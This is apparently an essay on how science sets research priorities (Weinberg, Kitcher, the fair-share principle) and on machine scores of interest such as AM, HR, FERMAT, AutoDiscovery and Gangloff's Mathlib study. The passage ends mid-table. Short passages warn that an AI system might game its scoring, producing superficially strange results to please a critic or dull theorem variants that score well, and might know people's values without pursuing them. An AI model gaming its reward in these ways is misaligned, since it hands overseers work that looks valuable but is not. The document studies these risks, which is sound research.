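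Station, the simulated research community, works roughly as Polanyi recommends, since its agents choose their own directions and read one another's papers. But the common standard he described came from thousands of people with different training. If a community's agents all run on the same model, their agreement that a problem is important may be little more than one opinion.

### Weinberg's criteria

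Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, thought that governments would have to choose between fields as research became more expensive. Weinberg (1963), in *Criteria for Scientific Choice*, complains that the expert panels advising the government consist of people who share the same enthusiasms, so that "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". He proposed five criteria. Two are internal, meaning that experts in the field can apply them:

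- Is the field ready for rapid progress?
- Are its scientists competent?

The other three are external:

- Technological merit: does the research serve a technology worth having?
- Scientific merit: does it throw light on neighboring sciences?
- Social merit: does it contribute to human welfare and values?

Weinberg wanted scientists from neighboring fields to sit on the panels because they are better able to judge whether the work matters to anyone else. He graded five fields. Molecular biology did well on every criterion and got an A+ for scientific merit. High-energy physics had excellent people with plenty to do, but he thought it was remote from the other sciences and rated its direct value to welfare and technology as "essentially nil". He made a similar complaint about human spaceflight. The behavioral sciences were relevant to every part of life, but he doubted that researchers knew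 how to attack their main problems. He gave nuclear energy, his own field, very high marks for technological and social merit, and admitted he was biased.

Victor Weisskopf, of the European physics laboratory CERN, replied to Weinberg in *Two open letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964). He accepted all three external criteria but rejected Weinberg's verdict on high-energy physics, which shows that people can agree on the criteria and still disagree about how well a field meets them.

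Weinberg's grades have a mixed record. He was right about molecular biology, but he also expected that a modest effort could develop reactors within 10 or 15 years that would tap a practically unlimited supply of energy. Such reactors still produce very little of the world's electricity. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN in 1989 to help physicists share information. Weinberg had allowed for such indirect benefits, and the Web suggests that they can be far larger than the direct ones.

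Weinberg thought society could support small, cheap projects that scored zero on all the external criteria, much as it supports artists, provided that the work was competent and the field was ready. By that standard, nobody would need to rank a study that an agent runs overnight on a laptop, but people would have to justify the cost of a data center full of research agents. Weinberg considered the external criteria more important than the internal ones, and scientific merit as important as the other two external criteria, but he gave no formula for combining the grades. He also asked who should define a society's values, and left the question open.

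### Markets and funders

In a market, priorities depend on how much money people can spend. Suppose a company could develop a drug for one million people who can each pay $1,000, or one for 100 million people who can each pay $2. The first would bring in $1 billion and the second $200 million. If both cost the same to develop, the company has a strong reason to choose the first, even if the diseases are equally severe.

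Governments and charities can pay for the second drug, and they also fund research that nobody could sell, such as most of cosmology. But officials and donors have their own missions, and the experts who advise them may have the conflicts of interest that Weinberg described. The people affected by the research usually have little say.

### Well-ordered science, step by step

Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science would give them one. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science’s Social Responsibility* describes most of the procedure, which runs as follows:

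1. Representatives with different needs and values state their initial preferences.
2. Scientists tutor them about the possible lines of research and what each might achieve.
3. The representatives explain their preferences to one another and revise them, out of respect for what the others want. They try to agree on which problems to address and how much weight each should have.
4. Impartial experts estimate the chances that research will deliver the desired results.
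5. A disinterested arbitrator uses the weights and estimates to draw up possible research agendas that fit a budget.
6. The representatives vote for the agenda that best reflects the wishes of the community.

Polling people would be far simpler, but Kitcher objects that a poll could mean "myopic voters choosing in ignorance of the possibilities" (quoted in Larroulet Philippi, 2019, *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*). An invented example shows how much the extra steps can change. A community can afford one of three equally expensive projects: a treatment for a rare infection that is often in the news, a vaccine against a common cause of diarrhea in children, or a cure for back pain.

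| Project | First choices in a poll | Weight after tutoring and discussion | Chance of success | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare infection | 50% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Childhood vaccine | 10% | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| Back pain | 40% | 40 | 10% | 4 |

The rare infection would come first in the poll. In discussion, most people change their minds after learning how few patients have it and hearing from parents whose children have been seriously ill with diarrhea. If the arbitrator multiplies weight by chance of success, the vaccine wins easily. Back pain keeps its weight but comes last because the experts doubt that a cure is achievable.

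For Kitcher, science is well-ordered if its agenda matches the one that ideal representatives would choose through this discussion, whatever institutions produced it. He thinks staging the discussion for a whole population would be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because real discussions are costly and real people fall short of the ideal.

### Can anyone use the ideal?

If nobody holds the discussion, somebody has to work out how it would have ended, which Larroulet Philippi argues is impossible. He distinguishes an ideal procedure from an ideal answer. A fair election is an ideal procedure because people carry it out as well as they can and accept the result. Kitcher's ideal is an answer that lists the projects the imaginary representatives would support and how much they would support each.

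The philosopher John Rawls also used an imaginary discussion to find principles of justice. His participants know nothing about their own circumstances and choose from a short list of principles, yet philosophers still dispute what they would choose. Kitcher's representatives, by contrast, bring every human interest with them and have to rank all of science. A small citizens' assembly would not settle the matter, because its members could not understand every line of research or devote themselves to everyone else's wishes as the ideal requires.

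Kitcher's main reply is an example. He thinks ideal representatives would adopt the fair-share principle, which Reiss and Kitcher (2009), in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, also defend. It requires each disease's share of research money to match its share of the suffering that disease causes:

share of funding = suffering from the disease ÷ suffering from all diseases

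If one disease caused four times as much suffering as another, it would get four times as much research money. Kitcher would adjust the shares if one disease were easier to make progress on.

Larroulet Philippi answers that the representatives might just as well favor the worst-off patients, spend equally on every disease, or aim for equal results, which would mean spending more on the hardest diseases. None of these rules would help them compare medicine with education or cosmology. This is a convincing objection to using the ideal to set exact budgets, but a weaker one where the rival principles agree. Under nearly all of them, a severe disease that mainly affects very poor people and gets almost no research money is underfunded. Larroulet Philippi also notes, citing the economist Amartya Sen, that people can recognize an improvement without knowing what would be perfect.

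The representatives also learn from scientists what research can achieve, and those scientists have careers at stake. Physicists may sincerely overstate what a new accelerator could achieve. Weinberg's remedy would help too, since tutors from neighboring fields have less reason to exaggerate. But the public would still depend on scientists to say which options exist. A language model could do the tutoring instead, although its developers' choices would influence what people hear.

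Critics have also objected that the ideal leaves out foreigners and future generations. That is a fair criticism of Kitcher's 2001 version, which appeals to the preferences of "the citizens in the society in which it is practiced" (quoted in Concept Cartography's *well-ordered science*). By 2011 he had widened the ideal to require a conversation "embodying all human points of view" (quoted in Jung, Kaiser and Seide), including those of people not yet born. The change makes the ideal fairer but harder to use, because nobody can ask unborn people what they want.

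Some critics reject the ideal altogether. *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (Keren, 2013) argues that there is no reason to judge research priorities by what an imaginary democratic discussion would conclude. *Commercialization and the limits of well-ordered science* (Fernández Pinto, 2015) argues that the ideal is a poor guide to commercial research because it takes too little account of how science's organization has changed in recent decades. A company that must earn a return has little reason to follow an agenda that no customer will pay for, even if well-informed representatives chose it.

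### Research and the burden of disease

The standard example of research that does not match need is the "10/90 gap", a 1990s estimate that only about 10% of the world's spending on health research went to the conditions behind 90% of the global burden of disease. Under the fair-share principle, those conditions would have received 90% of the money. The estimate is approximate and decades old, so it is better evidence that a large mismatch existed than of how large the mismatch is today.

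A system that allocated research money by burden of disease would need to measure suffering, which requires value judgments, such as how a year of blindness compares with a year of depression. *On the unfairness of the fair-share principle for health research* (2025) criticizes using the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international effort to measure ill health, to set priorities this way. It argues that doing so sidelines public health concerns and leads to inequitable funding.

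The principle can also mislead because people may need something other than research. Existing treatments could greatly reduce the burden of many neglected diseases if patients could get them. For those diseases, spending more on providing treatment may do more good than spending more on research, but a system that could only propose research might never suggest this.

### Machines that set the agenda

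Most AI in science has helped people pursue goals they had already chosen. Khosrowi (2026), in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, examines systems that help choose the goals, which he calls predictive discovery and recommender systems. Some forecast which pairs of concepts future papers will connect. One, by Sourati and Evans, also takes into account who has worked on what and with whom. It can look for discoveries that researchers are likely to make soon, or for "alien" ones that they would probably miss. Khosrowi asks four questions about such systems:

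1. Can they guide research successfully, and how could anyone tell?
2. What standards and values lie behind their recommendations, and are they the right ones?
3. Can they lead to anything truly new?
4. How can they take account of social, moral and political values, and which views of the aim of science do they fit?

Success is hard to measure because a published forecast can influence what researchers study. Suppose a system lists 100 pairs of concepts and keeps the list secret, and researchers later study 30 of the pairs. The next year it publishes a new list of 100, and they study 60. The system may have become better at spotting promising research, or researchers may have followed the list.

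Khosrowi distinguishes five effects such a system could have. It could speed up research that people would have done anyway, or lead them to worthwhile research they would have missed. It could save them from worthless projects, or draw them into worthless projects they would have avoided. It could also crowd out good work. The share of forecasts that come true does not show which of these effects occurred. A funder could show researchers a random half of the recommendations and compare what happened to the two halves. That would measure the system's influence, but someone would still have to judge whether the extra research was worth doing.

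The second question arises because research can be likely to happen for bad reasons. Researchers may be about to combine two concepts because they are fashionable, or because two well-funded laboratories already collaborate. Khosrowi warns against concluding that research is good because it is likely, or because nobody would otherwise do it. He thinks developers need, but have not supplied, an independent standard of pursuitworthiness, meaning how much a question deserves further work. The same problem affects models that learn scientific taste from citations.

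Khosrowi suspects that these systems recombine familiar ideas more easily than they find new ways of thinking about a subject. If whole fields relied on the same few systems, research could also become more uniform. The recent disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture gives some reason to doubt the first point, because it took a route that specialists had overlooked. But Erdős had posed the question 80 years earlier, so the case is better evidence that AI can find surprising answers than that it can choose good questions.

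The obvious answer to the fourth question is for people to set the goals and for machines to work out how to reach them. Khosrowi sees four difficulties:

- People often discover what they value during the research. For example, many concerns about bias in machine learning emerged only as the technology developed.
- The recommendations may already contain values that users cannot see.
- Researchers who want quick publications have an incentive to accept a recommendation without much thought.
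- Most existing systems do not let users specify the values that a recommendation should serve.

The last of these is becoming less of a problem, because people can describe their goals in plain words to agents built on language models. Khosrowi mentions Google's AI co-scientist as a possible exception. The first difficulty is more lasting, and is a reason to revisit a system's objective as results come in rather than fix it once at the start.

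### Should an AI that knows our values choose?

All four of Khosrowi's questions would be easier to answer if an AI knew exactly what people valued, but Heidari and Mohseni think people should still make the important choices. In their framework, the institutions and communities affected by research have authority over its goals, priorities and uses, while researchers have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretation. An AI may rank thousands of candidate questions, but a named researcher must take responsibility for each one pursued, give reasons for pursuing it and be free to reject the AI's advice. This applies even on the framework's urgent-need track, where people may give up understanding for speed.

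Heidari and Mohseni argue mainly by comparison with an election, whose authority comes from the voters. They cite Kitcher for the view that deliberation settles what is significant. But if Larroulet Philippi reads him correctly, Kitcher's ideal is the research agenda that ideal representatives would choose, not a procedure for choosing it. An AI that reliably worked out that agenda could then make science well-ordered without consulting anyone. It would even solve the problem that nobody can know what those representatives would choose. To rule this out, Heidari and Mohseni need the stronger claim that actual participation matters in itself.

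Any research agenda disappoints somebody, such as patients whose rare disease gets no money. They have more reason to accept the decision if they had a chance to argue against it than if a machine predicted, even correctly, that they would lose. Taking part can also change what people want, and they may reasonably prefer to go through that change themselves rather than have a machine predict it.

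The strongest reply is that scientists and funders already choose most research questions with little input from the people affected, as Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge. They answer that this is a reason to make deliberation more inclusive, not to replace it. That is the right ideal, but a government may have to choose between a closed panel and an AI that takes account of millions of people's preferences. If the AI represents those people better, it is a weak objection that it bypasses public deliberation, because the panel does too.

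AI might also widen deliberation instead of bypassing it. It could explain research options in any language, interview far more people than a committee could, and point out compromises. None of this requires perfect knowledge of human values, and Heidari and Mohseni's framework allows it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who has the final say. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that human judgment can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests, so they want people who overrule an AI to do so openly.

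Their other reason for keeping a human veto is that AI needs an independent check, since a system could know what people value without being motivated to pursue it. The companies that build the models raise a similar concern. Heidari and Mohseni point out that if science depends on a few suppliers, their design choices will make some questions easier to pursue than others, and they recommend open or publicly governed models for scientific use. Otherwise a company could influence the outcome of a public consultation by supplying the model that explains the options.

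## Scoring interest and surprise by machine

People cannot judge every idea from a program that produces thousands an hour, so designers have looked for scores that a machine can calculate by itself to pick out the concepts, conjectures or hypotheses that deserve attention. Many early scores come from mathematics, where a program can invent concepts and check examples without a laboratory.

### Hand-written rules: AM, Graffiti and HR

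Lenat (1976), in *AM*, described a program of that name that began with 115 simple concepts, such as equality and the union of two sets, and about 250 rules of thumb. AM kept a list of tasks, such as checking examples of prime numbers. Whenever a rule proposed a task, it attached a reason with a rating R. AM combined the ratings with three values, for the type of action, the type of information wanted and the concept involved:

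priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) ÷ 1,000 × (0.2 × action + 0.3 × information + 0.5 × concept)

The factor before the multiplication sign could not exceed 1. In Lenat's example, four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500 give a factor of 0.648. Checking was worth 100, examples 700 and primes 800, so the bracket comes to 630 and the priority is 0.648 × 630, or about 408. AM normally did the task with the highest priority and worked on it for about one second per ten points of priority, or 41 seconds in this example.

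AM started without any concept of number. One of its rules was to examine the inputs for which an operation gives an extreme result. When AM applied this rule to "divisors of", it singled out the numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. AM later conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way.

AM did not find any new mathematics by itself. Lenat had chosen the formula as a first guess, and its exact form mattered little. When he gave every concept the same initial value, AM did noticeably worse but still worked. Some settings mattered more. If narrowing a concept had been worth more than finding examples of it, AM might have kept narrowing the concept until no examples remained. AM also counted the same reason twice if it was worded differently in two rules.

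AM's most serious problem was that it could not write good new rules. Once it had moved from sets to numbers, it had to judge numbers by rules about objects in general. Lenat and Brown made the same diagnosis in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983). In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) observed that the "automated super-mathematicians" AM seemed to promise had not appeared. A fixed list of rules about what is interesting seems to become less useful as the subject changes.

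Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti produced conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It used several heuristics to derive them from a large set of graphs and their numerical properties, according to *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025). The best known, the Dalmatian heuristic, keeps a proposed bound on a property only if it holds for every stored graph and is tighter than all earlier bounds for at least one.

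Suppose some property has the values 5, 6 and 9 on three stored graphs, and the best lower bounds so far are 4, 5 and 6. A new bound that gives 3, 4 and 7 is accepted because it is tighter on the third graph. This test neatly removes conjectures that add nothing to the list. But a graph outside the collection may refute an accepted conjecture, and a bound can be tighter than earlier ones even if nobody cares about the property.

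Simon Colton's HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, applied a small set of general operations to tables of examples. *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (Llano, Ireland and Pease, 2011) shows how HR gets from divisors to primes by counting the divisors of each number and then keeping the numbers that have exactly two. When HR compares the new table with its other tables, it finds that every prime it has listed is also in the table of non-squares, and conjectures that no prime is a square.

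HR could rate a concept in several ways. As Tsoukalas and colleagues re-implemented them, the measures include:

- **Applicability**, the share of known cases that fit the concept. Four of the numbers from 1 to 10 are prime, which gives 0.4.
- **Comprehensibility**, which is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to build the concept. Primes are two steps from divisors, which gives 0.5.
- **Productivity**, the share of concepts in the theory that the program built from this one.
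- **Parsimony**, which favors concepts with fewer variables.
- **Novelty**, which depends on how many other concepts have exactly the same examples.

Llano and colleagues used HR to look for facts that would help verify the design of a system for moving money between electronic purses. After 1,000 steps it had produced 4,545 conjectures. Some runs produced as many as 12,000, of which very few were interesting. They got more promising results by steering HR toward the concepts in failed proofs about the design. This helped because it used information about what the users needed, which no general measure of interest contains.

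### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, replaces such lists of measures with a single principle. An observer stores everything it has seen and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Data are interesting while the observer is still getting better at compressing them:

interest = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

If a robot discovers a regularity that lets it store its records in 700 bits instead of 1,000, it earns a reward of 300. It earns nothing for noticing the same regularity again. Newton's law of gravity is a large discovery by this measure, because a short formula helps compress many observations of falling objects.

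Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded a system for making prediction errors, assuming that large errors meant there was something to learn. But a system can watch random static on a screen forever and never get better at predicting it. From 1991 he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead. The system then gets no reward for watching static, or for watching a dark room, which it can already predict perfectly. A 1995 version measured the distance between the observer's beliefs before and after an observation. Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti later called this distance Bayesian surprise.

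Compression progress gives little reward for learning Alston's telephone directory, because if the numbers are random, learning some of them does not help to compress the rest. But it can reward trivial regularities too much. A system that works out the timing of a traffic light from a year of video could earn more than one that finds the cause of a disease in a small table of patients, because the reward depends on how many bits a pattern saves, not on how useful the pattern is.

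The score also depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to a program that searches for statistical patterns, although a short program can generate them. Since no general method can find the shortest description of any data, the score measures what one particular learner can still learn. Schmidhuber intends this. He presents curiosity as a drive that helps an agent with tasks set from outside, rather than as its only goal, on the assumption that explaining the past better will help with future problems.

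### Learning the score: FERMAT and EvoAbstract

Tsoukalas and colleagues let a program search for the score itself. Their environment, FERMAT, is a successor to HR in which a program can define concepts, make conjectures and try to prove them. A second program, EvoAbstract, looks for a scoring function that leads FERMAT toward good mathematics:

1. A language model writes short programs that score concepts, using the best earlier ones as examples.
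2. Each scoring program guides FERMAT through a number of short runs. Its grade is the average number of items it finds from a list of known mathematics.
3. Every eight rounds, a language model extracts useful pieces from the best programs and adds them to a library for later ones.

For number theory, the list contained 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. For a finite field, here a number system with only 27 elements, it contained 67. The table gives the average number found in a 60-second run from three starting points. FunSearch here is the same method without the library in step 3.

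| Scoring method | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| HR's comprehensibility alone | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o's functions, average of 64 | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Learning the score clearly helped, but asking GPT-4o to write one without feedback did not help much. The library made less difference, since EvoAbstract did better from only one starting point, where its results varied widely between runs. Tsoukalas and colleagues think later programs relied too much on the stored pieces.

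Starting from arithmetic, the system discovered powers and prime numbers. But even the best functions scored equality too highly, which led to many redundant or empty statements. The system also rarely found the conjectures on the list.

FERMAT awards 1 for an item on the list and 0 for anything else, so a brilliant concept that no textbook contains would score 0. EvoAbstract therefore learns to rediscover mathematics that people have already selected. What it learns may also be a good guide to new mathematics, but the experiment cannot test that.

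### AutoDiscovery and Bayesian surprise

AutoDiscovery rewards changes in a language model's beliefs, so it needs no list of right answers. Agarwal and colleagues chose not to have the model rate how interesting a hypothesis is, partly because human scientists disagree so much about what is interesting. They ask the model only whether the hypothesis is true.

Before testing a hypothesis, the system asks the model this question *n* times. The answers vary, and the share of "yes" answers indicates how strongly the model believes the hypothesis. Other agents then write and run code to test it on the data. The system shows the model the result and asks the question another *n* times.

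It represents the model's belief as a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is as the probability that the data support the hypothesis. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) and tends to get narrower as *a* and *b* grow. The system starts from Beta(1, 1), which is flat, and adds 1 to the first number for each "yes" and 1 to the second for each "no":

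prior = Beta(1 + yes before, 1 + no before)

posterior = Beta(1 + yes before + yes after, 1 + no before + no after)

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior from the prior:

surprise = ∫ posterior(θ) × ln[posterior(θ) ÷ prior(θ)] dθ

Here θ is the probability, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The surprise is zero if the two curves are the same, and large if the posterior is concentrated on values where the prior was close to zero. The formula uses the natural logarithm, so the unit is the nat.

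Suppose *n* is 10 and the hypothesis is that children with more siblings read better. The model outputs "yes" twice before it is given the analysis, so its prior is Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 0.25. Afterward it outputs "yes" nine times, so its posterior is Beta(12, 10), with a mean of 0.55. The surprise is about 2.43 nats.

The system adds a belief-shift condition, under which surprise counts only if the mean crosses 0.5 or moves to or from exactly 0.5. In the example, the mean crosses 0.5. If the model had answered "yes" seven times after the experiment instead of nine, the posterior would be Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 0.45, and the score would be zero. The model's answers would still have gone from mostly "no" to mostly "yes", but the posterior gives the old answers as much weight as the new ones.

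The search then drops the size of the surprise and records 1 if belief shifted and 0 if it did not. If a model outputs "yes" five times out of ten before the experiment and six times out of ten afterward, its belief moves from Beta(6, 6) to Beta(12, 10). That is a surprise of only 0.13 nats, yet it earns the same reward as the 2.43 nats in the earlier example.

To decide what to test next, AutoDiscovery uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs. Each hypothesis is a node in a tree, and hypotheses that build on it branch off from it. The system works down from the top, choosing at each level the branch with the highest value of

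surprising results ÷ visits + C × √(2 ln(visits to parent) ÷ visits)

The first term favors branches that have often produced surprises. The second favors branches that the search has seldom tried, and the constant C sets its weight. With C = 1 and a parent visited 12 times, a branch with 4 surprises in 10 visits scores 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10, while a branch with no surprises in 2 visits scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58. The search tries the second branch again, because two visits without a surprise are weak evidence that the branch has none.

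When the search reaches a node with room for another branch, the language model reads the earlier experiments along that path and proposes a new hypothesis. A node can have more branches as the search visits it more often, which keeps the search from expanding one part of the tree too early. After the run, a separate procedure merges hypotheses with the same meaning.

Agarwal and colleagues ran the system with GPT-4o on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioral science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses per run. Compared with rival search methods, such as proposing hypotheses independently or always following the best branch so far, it found 5–29% more results that were surprising to the model. It did best by this measure on 17 of the datasets.

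For comparison, human annotators with master's degrees or doctorates in science and technology rated 1,620 hypotheses from four of the datasets. The hypotheses came from searches that used different rewards. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
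| Model says it is surprised | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interested | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

About two-thirds of the findings that AutoDiscovery identified as surprising also surprised the annotators, whom the paper calls domain experts. The annotators' familiarity with the topic made little difference. This is strong evidence that the change in a model's answers predicts human surprise better than the model's own report of surprise.

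But people found the surprising results no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. It may also be that the annotators judged sensibly, and surprise has little to do with how interesting or useful a finding is. The ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but neither supports using surprise as a measure of worth.

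### How surprise can mislead

A search that rewards surprise collects errors, even if its tests are no worse than anyone else's, because mistakes are often surprising. Suppose a model doubts 100 hypotheses, and 10 of them are true. A test that detects 80% of true effects and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones will confirm 8 true hypotheses and 4 or 5 false ones, so more than a third of the surprising confirmations will be wrong. If the model instead expects 100 hypotheses to hold and 80 of them do, the same test will confirm 64 true ones and 1 false one.

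Two annotators checked 175 experiments from one AutoDiscovery run and found that the system had carried out about 98% of them correctly. Errors may be much more common among the experiments with surprising results, however. More of the surprises came from hypotheses that the model had believed and the data did not support. In some of these cases, the dataset may only have been too small to show a real effect.

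Noise is a related problem, and its severity depends on how surprise is defined. In *Mutual Information Surprise*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a dartboard where a dart is equally likely to land on any spot. Any particular hit is very improbable, so a measure based on rarity rates every throw as very surprising, even though nobody learns anything from it. Bayesian surprise avoids this because a throw does not change what an observer believes about the board.

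Bayesian surprise can also fail in the opposite way, by giving an important observation too low a score. As an observer gathers more data, each new observation changes its beliefs less. Wang and colleagues give the example of the J particle, which lasted unusually long for a particle of its class. A single such particle would hardly have changed an estimate based on many ordinary ones, so a system guided by Bayesian surprise might have dismissed it. One remedy is to compare the observer with an imaginary beginner who has seen no earlier data, but then someone has to decide what the beginner believes.

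AutoDiscovery also measures how surprising a finding is to a language model, not to a research field. Agarwal and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption and expect models' knowledge to catch up with people's. Until then, a finding that every specialist knows may score as surprising, and a new one may score as unsurprising because the model had predicted it correctly. Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model would change which findings count as discoveries, even with the same data.

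A real surprise may not matter either. If the distances between a thousand pairs of sand grains turned out to be mostly even numbers of micrometers, the result would be very surprising, but it would only be a curiosity unless it pointed to some unknown process. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) warn that systems that choose the psychology experiment with the most expected information often end up with cases that are "statistically informative but theoretically dull".

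They propose adding a critic, a language model that scores each result for novelty, simplicity and signs of a more general principle. They warn that the critic could reward showy novelty, or that the system might learn to produce superficially strange results to please it. Their safer design combines novelty with several other goals, including robustness and the ability to explain many phenomena with shared mechanisms. They leave open how to weigh these goals.

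### What mathematicians single out

Instead of defining interest in advance, a designer can infer it from what people choose. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, did this for Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in the proof language Lean. He kept about 237,000 theorems that people had written by hand and used three labels to record which of them mathematicians had singled out:

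- **Marked** theorems are the 3,205 that contributors listed as main results in the documentation of a file.
- **Listed** theorems appear on one of four curated lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems or the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
- **Named** theorems are the 1,684 that the documentation calls by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem.

Gangloff described each theorem by features that a program can calculate as soon as the theorem is proved. Some are properties of the statement, such as its length, its number of assumptions and how low a probability a language model assigns to its wording. Others are properties of the proof: its length compared with the statement, the length of the longest chain of earlier results the proof depends on, and how widely those results are spread across subfields. A theorem's score is a weighted sum of its features. Gangloff chose the weights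 that best separated the theorems people had singled out from the rest, then tested the weights on files he had not used to fit them.

He measured success by AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a theorem people singled out above one from the same subfield that they did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For comparison, he used a language-model judge, which rated each theorem from 0 to 9 for its significance to mathematicians. He gave it the theorems' statements without their names.

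| Basis for the ranking | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length ÷ statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Use by later theorems | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features available at once | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature did as well as all of them together, which counts against systems that rely on one simple measure. Adding information about later use to the features did not improve the ranking. When the judge was also given the proofs, it matched the features on marked and named theorems and beat them on the lists. Gangloff's explanation is that the judge has learned which results people teach and survey. The judges he tried date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

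These scores are good but do not make a reliable filter. Only about 1.4% of the theorems were marked as main results. In a subfield with 10,000 theorems, about 135 would be main results, and at an AUROC of 0.783, around 2,100 ordinary theorems would rank above each of them on average. A system could use such a score to decide what to look at first, but people would still have a lot to read.

### Shared taste and worth

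Gangloff then asked how much the three groups' preferences had in common. He fitted one set of shared weights and allowed each group small deviations from it. For marked theorems, the shared weights alone gave an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.783 for the group's own weights. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, they kept

(0.758 − 0.5) ÷ (0.783 − 0.5) = 91%

of the signal. The figure was 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones.

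The shared weights favor theorems that have long proofs relative to their statements, rest on deep chains of earlier results, connect to several subfields and differ from previous results. But they penalize statements whose wording is improbable under a general language model. AutoDiscovery measures a different kind of surprise, a change in belief, but this penalty is another reason not to assume that results with high surprise scores from a model will interest a mathematician.

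Critics of Kitcher doubt that curiosity is uniform enough to rank research. These results partly answer that objection for mathematics. Giving each subfield its own weights did not improve the predictions. Individual authors had stable tastes of their own, but these differences were small compared with the tastes they shared.

The agreement also partly holds outside Mathlib. In Metamath, a library that a different community built, the shared weights predicted which results appear on the list of 100 famous theorems almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath, with an AUROC of 0.769 against 0.778. They did worse than chance on Metamath's named results that aren't named after a person, many of which are elementary laws such as the commutative law. In research papers, where proofs leave much of what they depend on implicit, the proof features reached only 0.626 and the judge 0.669.

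Mathematicians can share a taste for a theorem without that theorem being valuable. Gangloff acknowledges that people also single out a theorem because its author is famous or because it is easy to teach, and the labels do not record the reasons. The mathematicians who made the choices had similar training, so their agreement cannot show that a theorem would matter to every inquirer, whatever their interests. The study leaves out scientists who use mathematics as a tool, and it does not address whether a theorem is worth as much as a better vaccine.

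The scores might also stop working once a machine tries to maximize them. The people who wrote Mathlib were not trying to score well on Gangloff's features. A machine trying to do so could look for short statements with needlessly long proofs. Gangloff notes that a routine calculation can have a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines.

One of his tests suggests that this danger is real. A language model wrote dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, of theorems that people had singled out. An automated explorer can produce such variants in unlimited numbers. Some of the score's features drew on the text before a theorem in its file, which reveals that someone thought the theorem important. Without those features, the score ranked the original theorem first in only 33% of groups, compared with 21% for a random choice, and this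 small advantage did not carry over to new types of variant.

New definitions are even harder to judge. The features reached an AUROC of only 0.609 at predicting which definitions contributors had marked as important, while later use alone reached 0.677. This is a problem for programs like AM and EvoAbstract, which have to judge concepts before anyone has built on them. Gangloff suggests that an explorer keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by how much use it gets.

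## Citations, acceptance and benchmarks as stand-ins for value

Gangloff could study mathematicians' preferences because they had marked the theorems they valued. Most sciences have no such labels, but their reward systems record preferences through citations, conference decisions and benchmark rankings. A designer can train a system on any of these records without first deciding what makes research valuable.

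### Learning taste from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can expect:

impact = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …

Here c₁ is the expected number of new citations in the first year after publication, c₂ the number in the second, and so on. Scientific taste is then the ability to tell which of two papers will have more impact, and to propose ideas that will have a lot of it. Their method, reinforcement learning from community feedback, has three stages:

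1. **Collect comparisons.** From 2.1 million papers that appeared up to 2024, they formed 720,341 pairs matched by subfield and approximate date. In each pair, one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count.
2. **Train a judge.** A language model reads the two titles and abstracts, reasons in writing and picks the paper it expects to have more citations. It gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.
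3. **Train a second model to propose ideas.** This model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and suggests several follow-up ideas. The judge compares each idea with all the others, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In a group of five, an idea that beats three of the other four gets 0.75.

The best judge, which has 30 billion parameters, chose correctly in 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general model, managed 81.6%. An answer counted only if the model gave it with the papers in both orders. The difference is just 11 pairs and could be due to chance, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science. It is more impressive that the same judge had scored 69.7% before training, and that the improvement carried over to other tests:

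| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
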